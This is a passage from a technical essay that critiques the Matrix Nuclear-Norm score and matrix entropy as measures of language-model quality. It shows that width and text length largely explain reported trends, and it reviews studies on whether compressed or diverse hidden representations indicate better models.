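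The 1-billion-parameter model looks out of place when we sort the models by parameter count, but not when we sort them by width. It has the same width as the 1.4-billion-parameter model and scores within about 0.03 of it on all four collections. Wei and colleagues removed the 1-billion-parameter model from their plot of matrix entropy as an outlier. The two models have nearly the same entropy (0.5584 and 0.5587 on Wikipedia), even though the larger one predicts text better.

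### What width alone predicts

If a text's variance is spread evenly over all d hidden dimensions, the columns of the normalised matrix all have the same length. Their squared lengths add up to L, so each has length √(L/d). The calculations here hold only if Li and colleagues used their code's default D, the smaller of L and d.

If the text has no more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, the score keeps L columns and equals

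L × √(L/d) ÷ L = √(L/d).

If the text is longer than that, the score keeps all d columns and equals

d × √(L/d) ÷ L = √(d/L).

These formulas depend only on the text's length and the model's width. For a fixed text length L, the score rises with the width d until d equals L, then falls. The Pythia scores follow this pattern, which suggests that the typical text was a few hundred tokens long, with the longest texts in OpenWebText2 and the shortest in dolly-15k. Li and colleagues don't report the lengths, so this is a guess. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model has a width of 768, which is probably why that family's scores mostly fall as width increases.

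Li and colleagues ran one experiment with fixed text lengths, using passages from dolly-15k. The table compares their scores at 1,024 and 64 tokens with the scores that equal columns would give.

| Cerebras-GPT model | Width | Equal columns, 1,024 tokens | Reported | Equal columns, 64 tokens | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 768 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 256M | 1,088 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
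| 590M | 1,536 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1.3B | 2,048 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2.7B | 2,560 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 6.7B | 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 13B | 5,120 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

At 1,024 tokens, the formula comes within 13% of every reported score without using any information about what the models learned. Compression is therefore not needed to explain a fall from 0.88 to 0.50.

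The agreement may be partly luck, because many of the texts were probably shorter than 1,024 tokens. The smallest model's score of 0.91 suggests this, since it would be impossibly high if all the texts were that long. Wei and colleagues used passages of more than 512 tokens in the same kind of experiment, and Li and colleagues may have done the same. If the typical length was 700 tokens, the formula would give 0.80 for the 256-million-parameter model and 0.37 for the largest. Those values are too low by about a tenth and a quarter, respectively, but they still fall as width increases.

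At 64 tokens, the reported scores are 1.6 to 3.7 times as high as the formula gives for columns of equal length, and the models with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters stand out. Real columns differ in length, which matters more for short texts because the score then includes only the longest few. For the largest model, it includes 64 of 5,120 columns. When D = L, the share of the variance in the included columns is at least the squared score, so 1.25% of this model's hidden dimensions hold at least 17% of the variance.

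This may also explain why the same two models look anomalous on the question sets, whose texts are short. Li and colleagues suggest that these models use different compression mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that more of their variance lies in a few hidden dimensions, as happens with massive activations. Li and colleagues also report that both models score lower at 128 tokens than at 64. In their table, only the 13-billion-parameter model's score falls, from 0.4148 to 0.4032. The other model's score rises from 0.4053 to 0.4143.

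The length experiment also shows that dividing by L doesn't make scores comparable across texts of different lengths. The reported scores must already include this division, since the undivided sums would be far above 1, but the smallest model's score still doubles as the text grows from 64 to 1,024 tokens. The formula predicts a rise, because √(L/d) grows with L until L reaches d.

### Models of equal width

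Width and size usually increase together within a family, so it is hard to tell from one family whether the score varies with width or with size. Comparing the two families helps, because several Cerebras-GPT models have the same width as a Pythia model. The accuracies below are averages over seven standard tasks, which Dey and colleagues ran on both families without giving the models any worked examples.

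| Width | Model | Average accuracy | Score on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 46.2% | 0.544 |
| 2,560 | Pythia 2.8B | 51.3% | 0.541 |
| 4,096 | Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 51.2% | 0.466 |
| 4,096 | Pythia 6.9B | 54.0% | 0.485 |
| 5,120 | Cerebras-GPT 13B | 57.0% | 0.471 |
| 5,120 | Pythia 12B | 56.2% | 0.477 |

At a width of 2,560, Pythia is five percentage points more accurate than Cerebras-GPT, but their scores differ by only 0.003. At a width of 4,096, Pythia is again more accurate but has the worse score, and this holds on all four prose collections. Pythia 2.8B and Cerebras-GPT 6.7B are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 0.075.

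Cerebras-GPT 111M and Pythia 160M, the narrowest pair of models with matching width, show the same pattern. Both have 768 hidden dimensions, and their scores are nearly equal, at 0.674 and 0.672, despite a large gap in their losses on Wikipedia, which are 3.29 and 2.82.

The two families in these comparisons use different tokenizers, so the same text has a different number of tokens in each. This affects the score and the loss per token, but not the accuracies. There are also too few pairs to rule out that the score reflects some real difference in quality between models of equal width, but any such effect is small compared with the effect of width.

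### Matrix entropy has the same problem

Matrix entropy appears to do much better, with a correlation of −1 on all seven sets. But Wei and colleagues report each entropy divided by log d, the maximum for a d by d covariance matrix, to compare models of different widths fairly.

When a text has fewer tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, however, the rank is at most L − 1, so the limit is only log(L − 1). For 128 tokens, this limit is 4.84 in every Cerebras-GPT model. Dividing by log d gives 0.73 for the smallest model and 0.57 for the largest. The larger model would therefore appear to compress the tokens better even if both models spread them as widely as possible.

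Multiplying the published figures by log d recovers the undivided entropies. On dolly-15k, these are 3.97, 4.08, 4.10, 4.18, 4.11, 4.21 and 4.15 for the seven models, from smallest to largest. The fall with model size disappears, and the largest model has slightly higher entropy than the smallest. Measured by covariance effective rank, a typical passage occupies about 53 directions in the smallest model and 63 in the largest.

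The same calculation for the other sets gives these values:

| Texts | Entropy, 111M | Entropy, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 4.34 | 4.67 |
| Wikipedia | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| hh-rlhf | 3.82 | 3.96 |
| PIQA | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Winogrande | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| OpenBookQA | 2.38 | 2.36 |

On OpenBookQA, the entropy is between 2.35 and 2.39 for all seven models. It is practically constant, so the perfect correlation in the published figures comes from dividing it by log d.

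Pythia gives a similar result. On dolly-15k, the undivided entropy rises from 3.75 for the model with 14 million parameters to 4.18 for the model with 70 million. For larger models, it stays between 3.99 and 4.16 with no clear trend.

Wei and colleagues tested whether their result depended on the normalisation method by trying two alternatives, both of which turn entropy into an effective rank and divide it by d. Both alternatives still declined with model size, and they concluded that the result was robust. But dividing by d favours wide models even more strongly than dividing by log d, so these tests could not have revealed the problem.

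Wei and colleagues describe their measure as the ratio of the dimensions a text occupies to the dimensions available. This ratio is smaller in larger models because the number of available dimensions grows from 768 to 5,120, while the number occupied stays about the same or rises. Dividing by the available dimensions is defensible as part of the definition, but the smaller ratio isn't evidence of compression, because the text doesn't occupy fewer dimensions.

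Wei and colleagues also argue that matrix entropy is a finer measure than loss, because it continues to fall between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, where the losses they measured level off. The division by log d explains the continued fall. The levelling-off is also doubtful, because Dey and colleagues report that loss on the test set of the Pile, the models' training data, was 1.704 for the smaller model and 1.572 for the larger.

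Li and colleagues present the Matrix Nuclear-Norm as a faster alternative to matrix entropy, with "comparable evaluation accuracy". Its scores mostly agree with the published entropies because both fall with width. If the entropies are not divided by log d, the two measures disagree for Cerebras-GPT. On all seven sets, the models with higher entropy then tend to have lower Matrix Nuclear-Norm scores, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.96. For Pythia, the correlations on the four prose collections range from −0.53 to +0.15. A good approximation of the nuclear norm should usually rise with entropy for the same text.

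### Shuffled text, prompts and sampling

Shuffling or reversing a text doesn't change the model's width and usually changes the text's length very little, so it tests the score without the main source of distortion. Both teams tried this on Cerebras-GPT models and got opposite results.

Li and colleagues found that the original text scored lowest, shuffled text higher and reversed text highest, which they attributed to "increased information chaos". Wei and colleagues found that shuffling lowered matrix entropy and reversing lowered it further, and they reasoned that the damaged text contained less meaningful information. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but the two measures are supposed to capture the same property. Width can't explain this disagreement, which is therefore further evidence that the column lengths do not track entropy.

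The experiment with prompts gave weak results. Li and colleagues put one of three general instructions, such as a request to explain things as if to a five-year-old, before questions and answers from OpenOrca and compared the scores with those for no instruction. They report that the instructions helped all three models compress better. The average score did fall in each model, but by less than 0.01, and the score rose in three of the nine combinations of model and instruction. In tests by Wei and colleagues, matrix entropy fell in all nine combinations, but only by about 0.002 on average.

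The scores in this experiment are also oddly low, between 0.12 and 0.15. The same three models score at least 0.33 in every other published test. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from very different text lengths or a smaller D.

The score changes little when the sample of texts changes. For the Cerebras-GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, three random samples of 10,000 Wikipedia texts and larger samples of 15,000 and 20,000 gave scores from 0.5670 to 0.5699. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0005, but the standard deviation of these five scores is about 0.0012, which is still far smaller than most differences between models. But the main results give 0.5639 for the same model and collection, which is outside the range of the five scores. Something besides the choice of texts may have differed between the runs.

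Stability is also weak evidence that a score measures the right thing, because a score that depended only on text length and model width would be very stable.

### The ranking of chat models

Li and colleagues also used the score to rank chat models. They gave each model the prompts from AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena and scored the hidden states for its responses. The table sorts the models in their main comparison by average score, starting with the one that is best by this measure.

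| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.386 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.388 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.397 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.472 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.484 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.495 |
| Qwen 2-72B | 0.498 |
| Qwen 1.5-7B | 0.502 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.505 |
| Qwen 1.5-72B | 0.518 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 0.587 |

This ranking is hard to believe. Llama 3-70B ranks below its predecessor, Llama 2-70B, and even below Llama 2-7B, which has a tenth as many parameters, but it is clearly stronger than both on standard benchmarks and in Chatbot Arena's human votes. Qwen 2-7B ranks last, although it does much better than Vicuna-7B or Llama 2-7B on common tests of knowledge and mathematics.

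Newer versions of a model tend to score worse on this measure. Qwen 2-7B scores worse than Qwen 1.5-7B, Llama 3-70B worse than Llama 2-70B, and Llama 3-8B, at about 0.580, worse than Llama 2-7B. Qwen 2-72B is the only one of the four newer models compared that scores better than its predecessor.

Li and colleagues conclude from the good scores of some small models that efficiency does not depend only on size. They do not compare the ranking with any outside measure of quality, so only the scores themselves support their claim that the score "reliably ranks model performance". AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge responses, and Chatbot Arena uses people, but Li and colleagues take only prompts from them and report no win rates or Arena ratings.

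Scoring each model on its own responses adds another problem, because the models no longer process the same text. Some write longer answers than others, and longer texts usually get higher scores. In the length experiment, the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model rises by 0.099 between 128 and 512 tokens, about the same as the 0.098 gap between Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B. A difference in answer length could account for that whole gap, but Li and colleagues don't report the lengths.

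Within some families, the scores fall with size, as Li and colleagues expect. The Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters have widths d of 4,096, 5,120 and 6,656, and they score 0.462, 0.416 and 0.364 on the AlpacaEval prompts. If the score is proportional to 1/√d, as it is when the columns are equal and the texts have the same length, scaling the smallest model's score gives 0.413 and 0.363 for the other two. Width therefore accounts for almost the whole decline.

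The same rule doesn't fit the Llama 3 scores. The width doubles from 4,096 to 8,192 between the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the score should fall from 0.578 to about 0.41, but it falls only to 0.494. Longer answers or more uneven columns in the larger model could explain this, and so could a real difference in how the models represent text. For DeepSeek, the score on the Chatbot Arena prompts rises from 0.418 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model to 0.436 for the 7-billion-parameter one, although Li and colleagues report a consistent fall with size.

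### Stated limitations and later work

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score may suit only some models because it is sensitive to a model's architecture and training. They mention inconsistent results for the Cerebras-GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They do not discuss width, text length or the comparison of models on different responses.

A fairer test would compare models on the same texts, account for width, and check the scores against known accuracies. *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests other ways of judging a model without labelled answers. It compares how closely 12 methods estimate a model's ability on ten datasets. The paper's own methods, which use the model's uncertainty about its output, had the lowest errors.

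## Whether a more diverse representation is a better one

In the theory behind the Matrix Nuclear-Norm score, a large nuclear norm is a sign of varied predictions, and therefore good. But when Li, Xia and colleagues use the score to compare language models, they count a low value as good, as a sign of compression, and they don't explain the reversal.

Each view has support from other research, though nearly all of it concerns effective rank or matrix entropy and not the nuclear norm.

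### The case for compression

Before training, a language model's weights are random and its token vectors have little structure. Wei and colleagues compare training to noise reduction, in which the model finds structure that tokens share, discards redundant information and needs fewer directions. They also cite a theorem from quantum information theory. If we treat each token's vector as the state of a quantum system, matrix entropy gives the average number of qubits needed to encode a token. The theorem makes entropy a sensible measure of compressibility, but it doesn't show that compressible vectors lead to better predictions.

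Diff-eRank is the effective rank of the covariance matrix of a text's token representations in an untrained model, minus the same quantity in the trained model. A larger value means that training removed more directions from the representations. The researchers tested it on OPT models of five sizes, using questions joined to their correct answers.

| OPT model | PIQA accuracy | PIQA Diff-eRank | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA Diff-eRank |
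|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.619 | 4.65 | 0.276 | 1.41 |
| 1.3B | 0.714 | 6.29 | 0.332 | 2.14 |
| 2.7B | 0.733 | 6.77 | 0.370 | 2.34 |
| 6.7B | 0.756 | 6.95 | 0.360 | 2.28 |
| 13B | 0.767 | 7.27 | 0.366 | 3.03 |

On PIQA, accuracy and Diff-eRank both rise with every increase in model size. On OpenBookQA, both dip at 6.7 billion parameters. Diff-eRank also rises with every increase in size on four collections of longer texts, for example from 83.6 to 162.9 on Wikipedia. But all five models come from one family, and almost any quantity that grows with model size would correlate with accuracy here.

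### What subtracting an untrained model does

An effective rank of 60 means little by itself. Training could have lowered it from 140 or only from 70, because the starting value depends on the length of the text, how often words repeat and how wide the model is. An untrained copy of the same model, given the same text, provides that starting value. For a single model, the difference between the two ranks shows what training changed.

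Comparisons between models are harder because the reference point rises with width. Random directions overlap less in higher dimensions. For L tokens with random directions in d dimensions, the participation ratio is about Ld/(L + d). With 200 tokens, this is about 159 for 768 dimensions and 192 for 5,120. A wide model therefore tends to start with a higher participation ratio, which can then drop by more.

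The results for Cerebras-GPT suggest that this matters a great deal. On dolly-15k, Wei and colleagues report a Diff-eRank of 42.5 for the smallest model and 77.8 for the largest. The same team's matrix entropies, given in the previous section, correspond to trained effective ranks of about 53 and 63. If both sets of figures come from the same passages, the untrained ranks must have been about 95 and 141. The largest model would then use more directions than the smallest after training, and its Diff-eRank would be higher only because it used far more before training.

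In one experiment, Wei and colleagues kept the width fixed and trained OPT-1.3B further on Wikipedia. Diff-eRank rose from 2.140 to 2.161, and accuracy rose from 33.2% to 34.0%. When they continued training until the model overfitted, Diff-eRank fell to 2.156 and accuracy to 33.6%. This fits the compression view, but the changes in Diff-eRank are 1% or less, and the table does not include the variation between runs.

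The trend with size also appears only at the last layer. At the first layer, Diff-eRank on dolly-15k falls from 73.1 for the smallest OPT model to 41.8 for the largest. Wei and colleagues prefer the last layer because its output reflects the processing in all the earlier ones. That is a fair reason to measure there, but the claim that larger models remove more directions doesn't hold throughout the network.

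### The case for diversity

The opposite view comes from research on image models that learn without labels. Many of these models learn to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops. A model could do this by giving every image the same vector, so training methods include a way to prevent this. *Contrastive* methods, for instance, also push the vectors of different images apart.

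*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) showed that a milder failure can still occur, in which the vectors fall into a subspace with fewer dimensions than the model has available. It traced this dimensional collapse to strong alterations of the images and to the training process's tendency to produce low-rank solutions.

Garrido and colleagues give a mathematical reason why low rank should hurt performance. People usually use image vectors by training a linear classifier on them. The classifier multiplies the matrix of image vectors by a weight matrix and adds the same constant row to every row of the result, so the rank of its output is at most 1 higher than the rank of the image vectors. If the table of correct answers has a higher rank than that, the classifier can't reproduce it exactly. The argument also implies that once the rank of the image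 vectors exceeds the number of classes, raising it further doesn't improve the best possible training accuracy.

RankMe was tested on 110 models from five training methods, with 11 image datasets. Within a method, models with a higher RankMe usually had higher accuracy. Choosing the training settings by RankMe alone, instead of using the labels of ImageNet's validation set, would have lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

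Garrido and colleagues call high rank "only a necessary condition". A few degenerate models had full rank but poor accuracy, and on a dataset of car photographs the best model from one method didn't have the highest rank. They also advise against using rank to compare models from different methods, because other things also affect accuracy. Li, Xia and colleagues make this kind of comparison in their league table of chat models, which different companies trained in different ways.

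The image results may not apply to a hidden-state matrix. RankMe uses one row per image, whereas a hidden-state matrix has one row per token of a single text. If two different images get the same vector, no classifier can tell them apart. But the tokens of one text share a subject, so a good model might give them overlapping vectors. It could compress each text in this way while keeping different texts far apart. However, Skean and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, strong compression within each text also limits how far apart the texts can be.

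*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) notes that the collapse occurs in the output of the projector, a set of final layers that people discard after training, and not in the vectors they go on to use. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe on the projector's output, mostly to predict how well the vectors that enter it will perform.

### A damaged model with a higher rank

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) tested whether a fall in rank reliably indicates damage in language models. Wang further trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 1,024 hidden dimensions, for 1,000 steps under four conditions, with three random seeds each. The first, ordinary condition used the dolly-15k instructions. The second repeated only eight of those examples, the third used a learning rate 15 times as high, and the fourth used only one type of question.

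Wang measured every model on the same 256 held-out texts, pooling about 31,000 tokens into one matrix. The table gives the averages at the end of training.

| Training condition | Held-out loss | Centred RankMe | Covariance effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.530 | 812.6 | 174.8 |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.429 | 877.9 | 329.2 |
| High learning rate | 3.153 | lower than ordinary | 183.2 |
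| One type of question | 2.586 | 816.4 | 179.4 |

Repeating eight examples raised the loss by 75%, which increased perplexity from about 13 to 84. Both measures of rank also rose in all three seeds. The worst model therefore had the highest rank, so high rank was not a sign of a good model in this experiment.

This result seems to support the compression view, and the change is in the same direction as the tiny one that Wei and colleagues saw when OPT-1.3B overfitted. But the high learning rate also damaged the model, and in that condition centred RankMe fell by 3.6 times the pooled standard deviation between seeds. The covariance effective rank rose slightly, but Wang attributes the rise to seed noise. So the direction of the change depends on the kind of damage and on the measure. The fourth condition raised the loss by only 2%, which Wang considers too little to count as damage.

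With the repeated examples, the strongest direction's share of the variance fell from about 13% to 9%, and the total variance around the mean rose by about a quarter. The token vectors had spread apart, even though the model had become much worse at predicting the text. Wang doesn't know why overfitting has this effect.

Even centring can change whether RankMe rises or falls. In a second set of runs with the high learning rate, centred RankMe fell in all three seeds, by 4.7 to 16.4, but RankMe without centring rose in two of them, by 14.4 and 10.5.

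### What massive activations do to these measurements

Wang also measured Qwen3-0.6B before any further training. At layer 14 of 28, one direction held 99.5% of the variance in the raw hidden states because of massive activations. The covariance effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. A fall in rank could not serve as a warning at that layer, since the healthy model's rank was already close to the minimum of 1.

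Scaling every token vector to the same length raised the effective rank at layer 14 from 1.06 to 309. RankMe was much less sensitive to the dominant direction and rose from about 120 to 718. At the last layer, where massive activations have faded, scaling barely changed the effective rank, from 192.9 to 192.2.

Wang scaled the vectors and then subtracted the mean. Li, Xia and colleagues subtracted the mean first, as did Wei and colleagues. The order matters at the middle layers, as in the example of 100 tokens in the first section.

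### Rank as an early warning

A monitor that detects changes in both directions can be used without deciding which direction is bad. Wang built one from five statistics, including centred RankMe and the covariance effective rank. It adds up how far each statistic is from its usual value in healthy runs and raises an alarm when a total passes a threshold.

For each of three seeds, Wang trained a healthy model for 300 steps, then continued training it in four separate runs of 600 steps each. One run stayed healthy, and the others used the high learning rate, repeated examples or mathematics problems. Wang set the thresholds for each seed using only the healthy runs of the other two seeds.

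The monitor detected all nine harmful changes within 60 steps, but a simple check on the held-out loss detected them all within 30. The monitor was faster than this check in one case, by 10 steps, tied with it in two and was slower in six. It also raised false alarms on all three healthy runs, after 60, 450 and 460 steps. Healthy runs differ from one another by more than each run fluctuates over time, so two runs weren't enough to set a threshold for the third.

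The monitor helped identify the problem. Repeated examples triggered the alarm for a rise in RankMe, and a monitor set to detect only a fall missed them entirely. The other two changes first triggered the alarm for a fall.

After the switch to mathematics, the model's loss on new mathematics problems improved from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on the original kind of text worsened from 2.58 to 2.98. Both forms of RankMe ended slightly higher. Whether the model became better depends on what the developer wanted it to do, so a warning measure like RankMe can't determine that on its own.

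Wang's results come from one small model, and only one kind of damage clearly raised the rank. They refute the rule that damage always lowers rank, but they don't establish the reverse. The comparison with loss also sets a high bar for the rank measures, because the loss was computed on the same 256 texts. Still, anyone who already has the hidden states can compute the loss with little extra computation.

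### Rank rises and falls during training

Rank doesn't fall steadily as a model learns, though it should if compression were simply good. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Pythia and OLMo models through training. They took the last token's vector from each of about 10,000 texts, so they measured how spread out the vectors of different texts are, as the image studies did for images. They call their measure RankMe, but their formula gives the covariance effective rank.

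They found that rank changes in three phases during training. It first collapses while the learning rate warms up, and the model produces repetitive text. Rank then expands two- to threefold, and the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Finally, rank contracts again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, comes during this contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a test of science questions, improves during both the expansion and the contraction. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further cycles late in training.

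A small model that Li, Agrawal and colleagues analysed mathematically suggests why this happens. It learns common tokens first and spreads them out, which raises the rank. It then fits in the rare tokens by reusing directions that are already strong. The contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common, or when the model had as many dimensions as tokens. Low rank therefore has different causes early and late in training, and a single measurement can't distinguish them.

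Further training after this stage also changes the rank in both directions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its rank rose while it learned from example answers, rose again while it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Reinforcement learning helped the model solve more competition mathematics problems when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. The lower rank came with more reliable but less varied answers, so which version is better depends on how many attempts the user allows.

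Their findings are mostly correlations, as they acknowledge. But one of their tests intervenes on the representation by keeping only some directions of the hidden states and measuring accuracy on SciQ. Keeping only the ten strongest directions reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 97.0% to 15.5%, while removing only those ten left it at 96.6%. Compression in the sense of a fall in effective rank is therefore very different from discarding the weaker directions.

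A fall in rank can look harmful when a model is fine-tuned on a new kind of data. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that when a language model was fine-tuned on time series, which are sequences of measurements, its effective rank fell moderately on the new data but collapsed on ordinary text. The paper interprets the collapse as the model forgetting language. On the new data, the early and late layers lost rank while the middle layers gained it.

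### The dip in the middle layers

Rank also varies with depth. Skean and colleagues found that matrix entropy drops in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, then recovers towards the final layers. The dip deepens during training and is deeper in larger Pythia models. BERT, which uses context from both sides of each token, has little of this dip.

The middle layers are also good at some tasks. On 32 tests of text embeddings, including classification and clustering, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama3-8B's intermediate layers and its performance on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Both results seem to favour compression.

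But Skean and colleagues also found that a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning keeps higher entropy than the original, which they interpret as the model retaining more context. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) likewise treats high-entropy layers as the informative ones and selects them for speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts tokens for the full model to check. High entropy can also be a sign of noise, since Skean and colleagues raised it in the early layers by putting random tokens into the text.

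Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues explain the dip more simply, as an effect of massive activations. When they removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, at the layer where that token's massive activations arise, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. This is good causal evidence about the dip, but it doesn't show whether the low entropy itself helps with any task.

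They measured the hidden states without centring or row scaling, so a low value mainly reflects the length of one vector. In Wang's measurements of Qwen3-0.6B, the raw hidden states have an effective rank of 1.06 in the middle layer and 193 in the last layer. After scaling, the values are 309 and 192, so the middle layer is more diverse. Wang pooled tokens from many texts, and the result might differ for a single text. Even so, the usefulness of middle layers is weak evidence for compression if the dip depends mostly on one token.

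The best layer also depends on the task. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's hidden states and found the highest accuracy between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. When they used each layer to predict the next token directly, perplexity fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. In several models, it fell most sharply in the last layers, where entropy rises again. So a model can predict text well without having its lowest entropy where it makes the prediction.

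### Comparing finished models

In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared rank with benchmark scores across eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they pooled the last-layer token vectors from 100 prompts and computed the covariance effective rank and the participation ratio.

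Both measures correlated negatively with all three benchmarks, so models with more compact representations tended to score higher. None of these six correlations was statistically significant, which with eight models usually requires a correlation stronger than about 0.71. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar scores on one benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, although Mistral's representation was much more spread out.

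The measures better predicted scores on a task Chakraborty and colleagues designed, in which a model continues a pattern of symbols such as DYDYDY. The scores had a correlation of −0.79 with the participation ratio and −0.71 with the effective rank. Both correlations are statistically significant by the usual test, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tried.

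Width may again explain part of the pattern, because Chakraborty and colleagues divide both measures by the largest possible rank, which equals the model's width once each prompt contributes more than about 50 tokens. They also report each model's highest effective rank across several text lengths, and using the lowest instead reverses the order of the models.

### What carries over to the nuclear norm

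These studies measured quantities related to the nuclear norm, on matrices built in different ways. None of them computed the exact nuclear norm of a normalised hidden-state matrix.

| Study | Measure | Rows of the matrix | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | covariance effective rank | tokens of one text | centred, then scaled |
| Garrido and colleagues | RankMe | one per image | none |
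| Wang | RankMe, covariance effective rank | tokens of 256 texts | scaled, then centred |
| Li, Agrawal and colleagues | covariance effective rank | last token of each text | centred |
| Skean and colleagues | matrix entropy | tokens of one text | none in the formula |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | matrix entropy | tokens of one text | none |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | covariance effective rank, participation ratio | tokens of 100 prompts | centred |

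Wei and colleagues' Diff-eRank results are the closest evidence, because Diff-eRank uses the same matrix as the Matrix Nuclear-Norm score. But a fall in effective rank doesn't guarantee a fall in the nuclear norm, which gives more weight to weak directions.

Wang's results allow a more precise comparison, because the nuclear norm's soft count of directions lies between the covariance effective rank and centred RankMe. Repeated examples raised both measures, so they very probably raised the nuclear norm's count too. This isn't certain, because the count could be anywhere from 175 to 813 for ordinary training and from 329 to 878 for repeated examples, and these ranges overlap. With the high learning rate, RankMe fell and the effective rank rose slightly, so we can't tell whether the nuclear norm's count rose or fell.

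Massive activations are a problem here too, though a milder one. In the raw middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the same bounds put the nuclear norm's count between 1 and 121, out of a possible 1,024.

The Cerebras-GPT results in the previous section show that a low Matrix Nuclear-Norm score doesn't reliably indicate low entropy. So even if low entropy did indicate a better model, a low score would be much weaker evidence of one.
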